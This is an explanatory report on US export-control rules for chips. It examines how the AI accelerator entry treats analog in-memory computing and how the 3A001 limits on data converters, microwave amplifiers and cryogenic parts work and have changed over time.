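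The definition of an operation was also a problem. The notes counted 2N − 1 operations each time a unit updated an output from N inputs, and they counted each adjustable weight as an input. One output wire with 256 inputs and 256 weights does 256 multiplications and 255 additions, or 511 operations by the usual count. Read literally, the notes make N equal to 512 and the count 1,023, so a chip would have reached the limit at about 300 trillion operations per second as engineers normally count them. But another note required exporters to use the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

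### What BIS said when it removed the paragraph

The 2023 rule deleted paragraphs a.1 to a.4. The new entry covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" that reach the total processing performance (TPP) and performance density thresholds.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it rewrote the entry to cover more chips useful for training AI models and to ensure that everyone would do the calculation the same way. Besides the complaints about the undefined "operation", one commenter had warned that the term "bit-manipulation" might cover any kind of data processing. Another had asked how to score a programmable chip, which has no fixed calculating ability until a customer configures it. BIS considered publishing a practitioner's guide but simplified the text instead. It did not mention analog units in its replies to these comments or in its explanation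 of the new thresholds.

The omission of analog chips seems somewhat more likely to be an oversight, though BIS may have dropped them on purpose because none on the market came close to the threshold. BIS described the new paragraphs as an expansion of the controls and explained at some length why it was exempting chips not meant for data centers. It would be odd to release a whole class of chips in the same rule without mentioning it. The new formula also needs a bit length for each multiplication, and defining one for analog circuits would have complicated a text that BIS was trying to simplify.

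The agency has revised the accelerator rules several times since then, but the eCFR still had the phrase "digital processing units" in August 2026. The summary of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists changes for data centers, destinations and foundries, but none to the performance test.

### Two readings of the current entry

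On a narrow reading, the rules count only digital arithmetic. The entry specifies digital processing units, and an array of resistive devices is not one. BIS had written a test for analog units a year earlier and then deleted it, so a court or an agency lawyer could infer that the deletion changed the law. The formula also uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, but the array represents those numbers as a voltage and a conductance rather than as bits.

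The broad reading starts from the fact that nearly every analog AI chip also contains a digital processor. That brings the chip within the opening words of the entry. The exporter then has to calculate TPP, which the technical note defines as a total "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". The inputs do have a bit length when they reach the converters, and the results come out as digital numbers again. A note to the entry also gives in-memory processors as an example of the chips it covers. (Some in-memory processors are entirely digital, so the example does not settle the matter.)

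A hypothetical hybrid chip for data centers has digital cores that do 50 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 800. Its analog arrays do 700 trillion operations per second on 8-bit inputs, for a score of 5,600.

| Text | Arithmetic that counts | Score | License needed for China under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 entry | Digital and analog | 6,400 | Only if the interconnect reaches 600 GB/s |
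| Current entry, narrow reading | Digital | 800 | No |
| Current entry, broad reading | Digital and analog | 6,400 | Yes |

The broad reading is stronger for a chip like this, because its customers send it 8-bit numbers and get numbers back, and its data sheet would probably advertise a single speed for the whole chip. The narrow reading is much harder to avoid when the array is a separate product. *Efficient lattice field theory simulation using adaptive normalizing flow* (2025), for example, describes a physics simulation system that uses a resistive memory array for the multiplications and a separate digital chip from Xilinx for the rest. If that array were exported alone, it would be a chip with no digital processing unit.

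Even on the broad reading, exporters could disagree about the score. In the bit slicing described above, an 8-bit input arrives one bit at a time, and two 4-bit devices store an 8-bit weight. An exporter who counts this as one 8-bit multiplication and addition would add 2 × 8 = 16 to the score. But the array performs 16 small multiplications, each with a 1-bit input and a 4-bit weight. Counting them separately would add 16 × 2 × 4 = 128, eight times as much. BIS has told exporters to use the highest score when a chip supports several bit lengths, but it wrote that instruction for digital chips that switch between number formats.

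Circuits that solve equations fit the formula even less well, because they settle on an answer without a countable series of multiply-accumulate steps. The same is true of the programmable analog computers that Ulmann and colleagues describe, which solve differential equations by connecting integrators, adders and multipliers. Recent single-chip versions can solve a set of such equations within microseconds. An integrator has no TPP, even though BIS justified the original controls partly by the use of computers in weapons design, where differential equations are common.

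The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) told BIS that the 2023 rules as a whole were so complex that "reasonable parties can differ" about license requirements. A company with a fast hybrid chip would be wise to ask BIS for a ruling.

A chip that 3A090 does not cover may still fall under a less strict entry, 3A991.p. BIS added this paragraph in 2022 for any otherwise unlisted chip that performs 8 trillion or more operations per second. It is not limited to digital units, and its notes also list in-memory processors. Its anti-terrorism license requirement applies to countries such as Iran and North Korea, so it does not affect an ordinary commercial buyer in China.

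### Chips made on older processes

Two other parts of the accelerator rules are unlikely to close the gap because their criteria are based on advanced digital manufacturing. Foundries make resistive memory mostly on 22- to 40-nanometer processes, which use older, planar transistors.

The first is performance density, which brings in chips with a TPP as low as 1,600. It is TPP divided by die area, but only dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area. A chip made entirely on a 40-nanometer process has none, so the exporter would be dividing by zero. This seldom matters for digital chips, because those made on old processes rarely reach 1,600. An analog chip might reach 3,000 on the broad reading and still need no license. Above 4,800, the broad reading would cover the chip regardless of its density or process.

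The formula can also overstate density. Suppose a package with a TPP of 2,000 combines a photonic die made on an old process with a 100-square-millimeter digital control die made on an advanced one. Only the control die counts toward the area, so the density is 20, slightly higher than the H200's, even though the control die does little of the arithmetic.

The second, the foundry presumption, covers only advanced logic chips, so it doesn't require a foundry making an analog accelerator at 40 nanometers to ask how fast the chip is.

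Extending the presumption to older processes would not help much, because a foundry can overcome it by showing that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A digital circuit needs at least hundreds of transistors to multiply two 8-bit numbers, while an analog array can do it with one or a few memory devices, each with a transistor to select it. In principle, a billion devices that each did one 8-bit multiplication per microsecond would give a TPP of 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000, about the same as an H200. The array would need about a billion transistors, plus those in the converters. Nobody has built such a chip, and supplying it with enough fast converters would be extremely difficult.

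### What analog AI chips can do

Actual chips are much slower. In a 2023 *Nature Electronics* paper, IBM described one of the most complete research chips. IBM made it on a 14-nanometer process, with 64 cores that each have a 256 by 256 array of phase-change memory. It does up to 63.1 trillion operations per second with 8-bit inputs and outputs, at 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt. In a more accurate mode, it does 16.1 trillion per second. The chip correctly classified about 93 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

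The chip's capacity limits it more than its speed does. Its 64 arrays hold about 4.2 million weights, so a language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, would need nearly 1,700 chips. Those chips would also have to exchange intermediate results, which would bring back much of the data traffic the design is meant to avoid.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the American photonics company Lightmatter reported a processor that ran standard image and language models with nearly the accuracy of digital hardware. It does 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and uses 78 watts of electrical power plus 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, roughly the same as Nvidia's A100 from 2020 and a little over half that of the H200.

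The fastest commercial product of this kind is probably the EN100, which EnCharge AI, another American company, announced in May 2025. It computes with electric charge on capacitors instead of current through resistive devices. EnCharge advertises more than 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts for a laptop module, and about 1,000 trillion for a workstation card with four processors. The table shows how these chips would score on the broad reading, assuming EnCharge's figures are for 8-bit operations.

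| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP if analog arithmetic counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 64-core chip | 63.1 | 8 | 505 |
| Lightmatter processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| EnCharge laptop module | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| EnCharge workstation card | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia H200, for comparison | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |

Only the workstation card exceeds 4,800, and only if the exporter adds up the performance of its four processors, as CSET says the rules require for chips on one board. The exporter could then probably ship the card to China after notifying BIS, because EnCharge markets it for workstations and not data centers. On the narrow reading, the exporter would not even have to notify BIS, because the card's arithmetic is analog. The 2022 paragraph would not have covered the card either, because a standard expansion slot is much slower than 600 GB/s.

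Although the card has half the TPP of an H200, it is not a substitute for one. EnCharge lists its memory bandwidth as up to 272 GB/s, against 4,800 GB/s for the H200, so it would run a large language model far more slowly. Analog chips are also poorly suited to training, which changes every weight many thousands of times. Setting a resistive device accurately can take repeated pulses, with a measurement after each, and the devices wear out with repeated writing. The gap in 3A090 therefore makes little difference at present for the large models that worry BIS most.

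Precision may not remain an obstacle for long. In October 2025, a group at Peking University led by Zhong Sun, one of Ulmann's co-authors, reported a matrix solver in *Nature Electronics* that uses resistive memory devices that store only 3 bits each. One array finds a rough solution. Other arrays, using bit slicing, calculate how far off it is, and the first array then solves for the correction. If each rough solution is within 10 percent, three rounds bring the error down to about a thousandth. The group solved problems with 16 by 16 matrices to 24-bit precision, comparable to ordinary 32-bit digital arithmetic. *Hybrid Analog-Digital Approximate Inverse Preconditioning for Krylov Methods* (2026) similarly uses an approximate analog inverse to speed up a precise digital method.

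The Peking group estimated that larger versions of its circuits could deliver 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of leading digital processors at the same precision. It demonstrated the approach on radio signal detection, not on a language model. The group designed the solver in China and had a foundry make the memory chips, so a license requirement for finished American accelerators would not have stopped the work.

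## Which converters and radio-frequency chips are already on the control lists?

Entry 3A001 is much older than the accelerator entry and, unlike it, has a clear test for analog circuits. It sets numerical limits for data converters and microwave chips, and most of those limits come from the Wassenaar Arrangement. The fastest converters and the most powerful microwave amplifiers require a license, as do many slower or weaker parts that can survive radiation or extreme temperatures or that were designed for military use.

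### Converters

An ADC is controlled if its sample rate exceeds a limit that falls as resolution rises. The current eCFR text gives the following limits, in millions of samples per second (MSPS).

| Resolution | ADC alone (3A001.a.5) | ADC that shares a chip with storage or processing (3A001.a.14) | Anti-terrorism tier (3A991.c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 bits | 1,300 | 1,300 | 200 |
| 10 or 11 bits | 600 | 1,000 | 200 |
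| 12 bits | 400 | 1,000 | 105 |
| 13 bits | 400 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 14 bits | 250 | 400 | 10 |
| 15 bits | 250 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 16 bits or more | 65 | 180 | 2.5 |

The 12-bit converter in a radar with a bandwidth of 500 megahertz runs at more than 1,000 MSPS, far above the control threshold of 400 MSPS. A radar with a bandwidth of 100 megahertz can use a 12-bit converter at 250 MSPS, which only the anti-terrorism tier covers. A 12-bit converter at 100 MSPS is normally EAR99. The controls set no speed threshold for converters with fewer than 8 bits.

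Resolution here means the number of bits the chip outputs, even if noise makes the lowest ones useless. If a chip has several channels, the exporter uses the speed of the fastest one. If the channels can interleave, meaning they take turns measuring the same signal, the exporter adds their speeds together. A chip with four 12-bit channels of 250 MSPS each is below the limit unless the channels can interleave, in which case it counts as 1,000 MSPS.

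The limits in the third column are mostly higher. A 12-bit converter at 800 MSPS is on the list when a company sells it alone, but not when it shares a chip with the circuits that process its output. The entry gives no reason. One likely explanation is that makers of mobile-phone base stations buy these combined chips in large numbers. The same higher limits apply to circuit boards and instruments that contain converters.

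The rules for DACs start at 10 bits. A DAC with 10 or 11 bits is on the list if it accepts more than 3,500 million new values per second. So is any DAC with 12 bits or more above that speed. Between 1,250 and 3,500 million, a DAC of 12 bits or more is listed only if its output is also unusually good, which it can show in one of two ways:

- After a jump across its full range, the output settles to within 0.024 percent of the final value in less than 9 nanoseconds. That margin is about one step of a 12-bit converter.
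- When the DAC produces a test tone of 100 megahertz, the tone is more than 68 decibels stronger than the largest unwanted signal. In voltage, that is a ratio of about 2,500 to 1.

Many DACs calculate extra values between the ones they receive, which smooths the output without adding information. The exporter therefore divides the chip's update rate by the smallest number of values the chip can output for each one it receives. If a DAC updates 4,800 million times a second and always calculates at least three extra values for each one it receives, its rate counts as 1,200 million and it stays off the list.

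A direct digital synthesizer is a chip that calculates a wave and feeds it to a built-in DAC, so it can change frequency almost instantly. The list covers synthesizers whose DAC has 12 bits or more and a clock of 1.25 gigahertz or faster, or 10 or 11 bits and a clock of 3.5 gigahertz or faster. Complete synthesizer assemblies are listed based on how fast they change frequency. Between 4.8 and 31.8 gigahertz, for example, an assembly is listed if it can jump by more than 2.2 gigahertz in under 100 microseconds. Radios and radars that hop between frequencies this quickly are hard to jam.

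Oscillators have a limit for phase noise, the small random timing errors that spread a pure tone into neighboring frequencies. The limit is a formula:

Noise limit = −(126 + 20 log₁₀ F − 20 log₁₀ f)

F is the distance from the tone in hertz, and f is the tone's frequency in megahertz. The result is the noise limit for a slice of spectrum one hertz wide, in decibels relative to the tone. For a 10-gigahertz oscillator measured 1 kilohertz from the tone, the limit is −(126 + 60 − 80) = −106, and an oscillator with less noise than that is on the list. A radar needs such a clean tone to detect a slow-moving target, because the target's echo differs only slightly in frequency from the much stronger reflection off the ground.

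### Microwave amplifiers and transistors

Power is harder to generate at higher frequencies, so the power limits for microwave parts generally fall as frequency rises. For MMIC amplifiers, most of the limits also require a minimum fractional bandwidth, which is the width of the amplifier's frequency range divided by the frequency at its center. These are some of the limits in 3A001.b.2 and b.3:

| Frequency | MMIC amplifier: peak power above | MMIC amplifier: bandwidth above | Single transistor: peak power above |
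|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 to 2.9 GHz | 75 W | 15% | 400 W |
| 3.7 to 6.8 GHz | 20 W | 15% | 60 W |
| 8.5 to 12 GHz | 5 W | 10% | 15 W |
| 16 to 31.8 GHz | 3 W | 10% | 7 W |
| 31.8 to 37 GHz | 0.1 billionths of a watt | No minimum | 0.5 W |

An amplifier chip for 8 to 12 gigahertz has a bandwidth of 4 gigahertz around a center of 10, or 40 percent. It operates in two of the list's frequency bands, one with a limit of 10 watts and one with a limit of 5. The lower limit applies in such cases, so the chip needs a license if it delivers 6 watts. A ship's navigation radar works between 9.3 and 9.5 gigahertz, a bandwidth of only about 2 percent, so b.2 does not cover an amplifier chip made for that band, however powerful it is.

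The bandwidth condition separates many civil parts from military ones, because a civil transmitter usually stays in the band its license allows, while a military radar or jammer benefits from a wide range of frequencies. Some civil parts still exceed the bandwidth threshold. A 5G amplifier for 3.4 to 3.8 gigahertz has a bandwidth of 11 percent and is not controlled, but one that covers 3.3 to 4.2 gigahertz has a bandwidth of 24 percent and avoids control only if it stays within the power limit.

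The list controls amplifier chips that operate between 31.8 and 37 gigahertz, or above 90 gigahertz, if their output power exceeds a ten-billionth of a watt. Any working amplifier exceeds that, so the list in effect covers every amplifier chip in those ranges.

Only one of the controls on transistors has a bandwidth condition. The United States added it in 2019 as paragraph b.3.f, which covers transistors that can deliver more than 5 watts at every frequency from 8.5 to 31.8 gigahertz. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) counted these transistors among five recent or developing technologies that it called essential to national security.

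Transmit/receive modules, the units behind each small element of an electronically steered radar antenna, have their own paragraph. A module is on the list if it works above 2.7 gigahertz, can shift the phase of its signal (which is how the antenna steers its beam), has a bandwidth of at least 5 percent, and meets two formulas:

Peak power in watts > 505.62 / (highest frequency in GHz)²

Length of one side in centimeters ≤ 15 / (lowest frequency in GHz)

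For a single-channel module that works from 9 to 10 gigahertz, these formulas give about 5.1 watts and 1.7 centimeters. The second formula gives half the wavelength of the signal. Antenna elements have to sit about that close together to steer the beam widely without creating false copies of it, so a larger module would not fit behind its element. This paragraph of the control list comes closest to describing a radar part, and it uses physical properties rather than the buyer's intended use.

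A note to the entry excludes MMICs specially designed for another product, such as a car or a telecommunications system. The exporter classifies such a chip by the status of that product instead. This matters for car radars, which work at 76 to 81 gigahertz. In that range, the entry covers MMICs with a power output above 10 milliwatts and a bandwidth above 5 percent, and a car radar chip could easily exceed both limits.

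The accelerator controls extend to other entries through ".z" paragraphs, one of which applies to microwave amplifiers and transistors. Amplifiers don't perform multiply-accumulate operations, so it is hard to see what that paragraph could cover.

### Radiation, temperature and military design

Some limits concern resistance to radiation rather than speed or power. Any integrated circuit, including a simple amplifier or regulator, is on the list if its maker designed or rated it to withstand a total radiation dose of 500,000 rads. Two further tests cover a sudden burst of radiation and a stream of neutrons, both of which a nuclear explosion produces.

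The temperature rule covers only certain types of chip, including converters, processors and some memories, that are rated to work above 125 °C, below −55 °C, or over the whole range between the two, which is the traditional military range. A 12-bit converter that takes only 10,000 samples a second is therefore on the list if its data sheet gives a range of −55 to 125 °C. An operational amplifier with the same rating isn't, because amplifiers are not among the listed types. Chips for civil cars and trains are exempt.

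Entry 3A101 covers ADCs usable in missiles, with no minimum speed. The converter must be specially designed to meet military specifications for rugged equipment, or for military use. Converters designed for military use must also be radiation-hardened, or hermetically sealed and rated for temperatures from below −54 °C to above 125 °C. The State Department licensed these converters in 2001, according to the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 3*, the electronics chapter of the control list at that time. They now come under the Commerce Department.

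Entry 3A611 covers military electronics that are not on the US Munitions List, as well as parts specially designed for them or for the military electronics on that list. It applies regardless of performance, so a slow amplifier designed only for a military radar can fall under 3A611 while a better one from an ordinary catalog does not. One paragraph of the entry sets milder controls for simple parts such as connectors, fans and knobs.

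The Munitions List itself includes certain transmit/receive modules and MMICs, custom chips programmed for weapons, and some electronics for spacecraft.

### Which destinations need a license

The same performance limit can have very different effects, depending on the reason for control:

| Parts | License needed for |
|---|---|
| Converters above the 3A001 limits | Countries outside a group of close partners, mostly Wassenaar members |
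| Microwave amplifier chips and transistors | Every country except Canada |
| The same microwave parts for civil telecommunications | Countries outside the group of close partners |
| Converters for missiles, and most military electronics | Every country except Canada |
| Converters in the anti-terrorism tier | A few countries, such as Iran and North Korea |

An American company can send a very fast converter to a radar maker in Germany without a license, but it needs a license to send the same customer a 6-watt amplifier chip for 8 to 12 gigahertz. It doesn't need a license if a German company wants the amplifier for a civil satellite link.

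Two license exceptions narrow the requirements further. One, GBS, lets companies ship listed converters without a license to a large group of countries that includes Brazil and Taiwan but not China. It also covers amplifier chips for civil telecommunications, but not single transistors. The other allows small shipments to the same countries, up to $5,000 for converters and $3,000 for microwave parts with a civil telecommunications use. Neither exception covers converters also listed for missile reasons.

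The civil telecommunications rule changes little for China. A Chinese base-station maker still needs a license for an amplifier above the limits, because China is outside the group of close partners and neither exception is available there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2005 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2006) set out a general policy of approving such license applications, case by case, if the bureau found that the goods were for civilian use or would not make a significant military contribution harmful to American security. The bureau has a policy of denying applications for military electronics under 3A611.

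### How the limits rose

In 2001, a 12-bit converter needed a license for export to many countries if it took more than 5 million samples per second. The limit is now 80 times as high. The table shows the limit at each stage in millions of samples per second (MSPS). The first two rows are calculated from conversion times, which the regulations used then instead of sample rates.

| Date of text | 8-bit | 10-bit | 12-bit | 14-bit | 16-bit |
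|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| December 2003 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| July 2005 | 500 | 200 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| August 2009 | 500 | 200 | 105 | 10 | 2.5 |
| May 2011 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 125 | 20 |
| August 2026 | 1,300 | 600 | 400 | 250 | 65 |

The 14-bit limit rose most, by a factor of 500, while the 10-bit limit rose only sixfold.

Wassenaar members agree on changes at a meeting each December. In 2002 they made the first large change, raising the threshold for 12-bit converters from 5 to 50 MSPS. The United States adopted it a year later through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2002 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2003). Converters no longer covered by 3A001 moved to the anti-terrorism tier, so they still needed a license for the countries under that control.

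Until 2005 the list measured conversion time, the time a converter takes to produce one result, and assumed that the sample rate was its inverse. That assumption fails for pipelined converters, which start new conversions before earlier ones finish. If each conversion takes 100 nanoseconds but ten are in progress at once, the chip delivers 100 MSPS, while the old calculation gives only 10. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2004 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2005) therefore replaced conversion time with output rate. It also split the lowest band in two and raised the 8-bit limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) later changed the term again, to "sample rate".

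In August 2009, the limit for 12-bit converters was 105 MSPS. Two years later it nearly doubled, and the limits for higher resolutions rose much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) explained that digital signal processing had become much faster and more capable since the last revision.

That explanation is incomplete, because faster processors also make a fast converter more useful in a military radar. In the same rule, BIS raised a limit for signal analyzers, which are laboratory instruments, because new communications standards needed more bandwidth, and it noted growing military use above the new limit. It also moved the edge of a microwave band from 6 to 6.8 gigahertz because commercial satellites mostly used frequencies between 5.7 and 6.7 gigahertz. Officials seem to raise the limits as civil demand grows,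 while trying to keep them below what the military needs.

When BIS relaxed a limit on processor connections in 2005, it said the new threshold was just below what some military systems were using. A year later it dropped the limit, because such connections had become part of mass-market products and controls on them could no longer work.

In 2011, BIS also reset the anti-terrorism tier to the limits that 3A001 had just dropped, saying this would not threaten national security. Those limits still apply, although the 3A001 limits have risen again since. A 12-bit converter at 300 MSPS, which the 2011 text of 3A001 covered, is now in the anti-terrorism tier.

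Microwave limits have moved in different directions. The 2001 list covered microwave integrated circuits that worked above 3 gigahertz, whatever their power, but exempted those for equipment in internationally allocated radio bands up to 31 gigahertz. By 2009 the limits depended on power and bandwidth, much as they do today. Some have since become stricter. The lowest frequency for amplifier chips and transistors fell from 3.2 to 2.7 gigahertz, which added parts for a band that many air-surveillance radars use. The limit for transistors between 8.5 and 12 gigahertz went from 20 watts of average power to 15 watts of peak power, so the list now includes an 18-watt transistor that the 2009 limit did not cover.

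### Chips for extreme cold

The analog parts added to the control lists most recently are for quantum computers. Many of these machines store information in superconducting circuits that work at a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero. Reading a result requires detecting an extremely weak microwave signal, and an ordinary amplifier would add too much noise to make it out.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) created entry 3A901 for two kinds of chip and device:

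- CMOS integrated circuits (the standard type of silicon chip) designed to work at 4.5 kelvin, about −269 °C, or colder. Designers can put these next to the quantum processor to control it, which reduces the number of cables from the warm electronics outside.
- Parametric amplifiers designed to work below 1 kelvin, at frequencies between 2 and 15 gigahertz, with a noise figure below 0.015 decibels. By engineers' usual reference, such an amplifier adds about as much noise as an object at 1 kelvin.

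*Qualms About Quantum*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide to the rule, explains that these parts improve the performance of quantum processors. The entry covers only chips that the temperature rule in 3A001 does not already cover. Converters rated for such cold were already listed, because the older rule covers any converter that can work below −55 °C.

A group of like-minded governments introduced these controls as matching national measures outside Wassenaar, where Russia can block a new limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put them in a new series of entries whose third character is 9, so that exporters can tell them from controls agreed in the multilateral regimes. Exporting the items to any country requires a license, but BIS created a license exception for countries with equivalent controls. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive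 Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor*, the exception covers exports to those countries, shipments among them and transfers within them. BIS keeps a chart of which countries qualify for which items.

This arrangement is faster than waiting for consensus, and it gives other governments a reason to join, because their companies can then receive the goods without a license. It worked for cryogenic parts because few companies make them and few laboratories buy them. A limit on ordinary amplifiers would affect far more sellers in more countries.

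### The lists of other countries

The European Union copies the Wassenaar limits into an annex of its dual-use regulation under the same codes the United States uses, so its converter limits are also under 3A001. Britain kept the EU's structure after it left the union. Japan covers electronics in item 7 of its own control table and puts the numerical limits in a separate ministerial ordinance. Britain and Japan added controls on cryogenic chips in 2024, and the EU followed in 2025.

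License requirements differ between countries despite the shared numbers. The United States, for example, has an additional national rule that requires a license for microwave amplifier chips going to nearly every country. An EU general authorization lets companies send most listed goods to close partners, including the United States and Japan, without applying each time.

China, which is outside Wassenaar, combined several older lists into a single dual-use list in December 2024. It focuses on goods related to weapons of mass destruction and on materials such as gallium, rather than on grading converters by speed as Wassenaar does.

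### What the lists leave out

Most analog chips are on none of these lists. Operational amplifiers, voltage regulators, voltage references, clock chips and sensor interfaces have no performance limits in 3A001, and the anti-terrorism tier does not cover them. That tier also has no paragraph for DACs or microwave amplifiers, so those below the 3A001 limits are normally EAR99. The exceptions are chips that withstand high doses of radiation and those specially designed for military equipment.

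Nearly all power parts are outside the list. The paragraph on power switches and diodes covers only those that block more than 300 volts, carry more than 1 ampere and can run at an internal temperature above 215 °C. Ordinary silicon parts typically have a limit of 150 or 175 °C.

The microwave limits are also poorly suited to receivers because they are based on output power, which matters for a transmitter, while the first amplifier behind a receiving antenna needs low noise. Below 31.8 gigahertz, a receiving amplifier rarely produces enough power to reach a limit, however sensitive it makes the radar. Among the amplifier limits, only the one for parametric amplifiers that operate near absolute zero uses a noise figure.

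The limits for amplifier chips and transistors don't apply below 2.7 gigahertz. Satellite navigation signals, at about 1.2 and 1.6 gigahertz, and the 2.4-gigahertz radio links on many drones are below that threshold. A small drone might also use a 12-bit converter that takes a million samples a second to monitor its battery and motors. The limit in 3A001 is 400 times that rate.

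## Why are analog and mixed-signal parts harder to classify than AI accelerators?

Texas Instruments' ADS42LB69 and ADS42LB49 analog-to-digital converters have the same package, top speed of 250 million samples per second (MSPS) and power consumption of 820 milliwatts per channel, and their measured accuracy differs by less than a tenth of a bit. An American exporter needs a license to send the LB69 to China but can usually ship the LB49 without one. The limits in export control entry 3A001 depend on nominal resolution, and the converters' shared data sheet, *ADS42LBx9 14- and 16-Bit, 250-MSPS, Analog-to-Digital Converters* (2012), describes the LB69 as a 16-bit converter and the LB49 as a 14-bit one. The limit is 65 MSPS at 16 bits and 250 MSPS at 14 bits, which the LB49 reaches but does not exceed.

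Total processing performance (TPP) is a crude measure of an accelerator, but a chip with a much higher TPP can do much more arithmetic. A converter's nominal resolution is a weaker guide to what it can do.

### Nominal and effective bits

A perfect converter would make no errors except rounding. For a sine wave that fills its input range, the signal would be 6.02n + 1.76 decibels stronger than the rounding noise, where n is the number of bits. Real converters add noise and distortion of their own. Engineers compare the signal with all of this noise and distortion, a ratio called SINAD, and then calculate how many bits a perfect converter would need to do equally well. The result is the effective number of bits (ENOB):

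ENOB = (SINAD − 1.76) / 6.02

With an input signal of 170 megahertz, the LB69 has a SINAD of 73.1 decibels, so its ENOB is (73.1 − 1.76) / 6.02 = 11.85. The LB49 has a SINAD of 72.6 decibels and an ENOB of 11.76.

The 16-bit LB69 and the 14-bit LB49 probably contain the same converter, though the data sheet doesn't confirm it. Four pins that carry the lowest bits on the LB69 carry no measurements on the LB49. The typical linearity error is 3 steps on the LB69 and 0.75 steps on the LB49. Because a 14-bit step is four times as large, the error in volts is the same. Even so, Texas Instruments' product page *ADS42LB69IRGCR* lists the 16-bit chip under 3A001. The company puts a related 14-bit chip with a different output connection under 3A991, the less restrictive anti-terrorism tier.

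The reverse also happens, when chips with the same legal status differ in usefulness. The ADS4249 is another 14-bit, 250 MSPS converter in the anti-terrorism tier. Texas Instruments' *ADS4249*, its product page, gives an ENOB of 11.45, and Texas Instruments' *ADS4249* (2011), its data sheet, gives a total power of 560 milliwatts for two channels. To compare such chips, engineers often use a figure of merit, the energy a converter spends per distinguishable level:

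Energy per step = power / (2^ENOB × sample rate)

For one channel of the ADS4249, that is 0.28 / (2^11.45 × 250 million), or about 0.40 trillionths of a joule (picojoules).

| Converter | Nominal bits | ENOB | Power per channel | Energy per step | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS42LB69 | 16 | 11.85 | 820 mW | 0.89 pJ | 3A001 |
| ADS42LB49 | 14 | 11.76 | 820 mW | 0.95 pJ | 3A991 |
| ADS4249 | 14 | 11.45 | 280 mW | 0.40 pJ | 3A991 |

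Which converter is better depends on the application. In a radar with 1,000 receiving channels, the converters alone would use 820 watts with the LB49 and 280 watts with the ADS4249. The designer of a ground station with plenty of power might still choose the LB49 because it can pick out slightly weaker signals, while the designer of a receiver for a small drone would probably prefer the ADS4249.

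The rule also applies the same speed limit to newer converters that use much less power and have slightly better signal-to-noise ratios. The ADC3648, again 14 bits at 250 MSPS, uses 250 milliwatts per channel, according to Texas Instruments, which is less than a third of the LB49's power. With a 70-megahertz input, its signal is 73.8 decibels above the noise, compared with 73.1 for the LB49 on the same input range.

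A note in 3A001 specifically excludes effective number of bits (ENOB) as the basis for the limits. One likely reason is that ENOB depends on how the maker tests the chip. The LB69 reaches 11.85 bits with an input range of 2 volts and 12.03 bits when the customer switches it to 2.5 volts. Its guaranteed minimum signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio on the 2-volt range is 69.6 decibels, which works out to 11.27 bits. If the limit were 12 effective bits, a software setting could determine whether the chip was on the list. The number of output bits is a worse measure of quality, but an exporter can simply count them.

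### Chips that convert and process

The limits also depend on whether the converter is sold alone (3A001.a.5), on a chip that also processes the data (3A001.a.14) or on a circuit board. A board gets the higher limit even if it only outputs the measurements.

| Product | Speed that counts | Limit | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-bit converter, 800 MSPS, alone | 800 | 400 | Yes |
| The same converter on a chip that processes its output | 800 | 1,000 | No |
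| The same converter on a circuit board | 800 | 1,000 | No |
| 16-bit converter, 125 MSPS, alone | 125 | 65 | Yes |
| The same converter on a chip that processes its output | 125 | 180 | No |

A military buyer would lose nothing by choosing the chip with processing if it also gives access to the raw measurements, as some chips do. The ADC3648 and its 500 MSPS version, the ADC3649, have digital circuits that pick out a narrow band of frequencies and discard the rest. According to Texas Instruments, customers can bypass these circuits and read the 14-bit measurements directly. A maker can therefore qualify for the higher limit by adding processing that the customer can turn off.

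The entry does not specify how much processing is enough. BIS addressed a similar problem in its rule for high-bandwidth memory, under which adding a simple control chip does not change the classification, but 3A001 has no such provision. The LB69 contains a digital gain stage, which multiplies each measurement before output, but Texas Instruments classifies it as a plain converter, which suggests that the company does not count gain as processing. The distinction does not matter for the LB69, because 250 MSPS exceeds both 16-bit limits, but it would determine whether a 16-bit converter at 125 MSPS needs a license.

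Processing also makes a chip's bit count less clear. After filtering, the ADC3648 can output 16-bit or 32-bit words. An exporter who counted 16 bits at 250 MSPS would conclude that the chip exceeds the limit of 180 MSPS. But the note to a.14 bases the count on the output bits "of the ADC", which most naturally means the 14-bit converter inside the chip. Texas Instruments also sells the chip as a 14-bit part.

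The ZU28DR, one of the first models in AMD's RFSoC family, combines on a single chip eight 12-bit ADCs that run at 4,096 MSPS, eight 14-bit DACs that run at about 6,550 MSPS, four main processor cores and a large area of programmable logic. AMD sells the family for 5G base stations and cable networks as well as radar. The ADCs run at four times the a.14 limit, so the ZU28DR is on the list. But its programmable logic leaves the factory blank, and the chip processes nothing until a customer loads a design.

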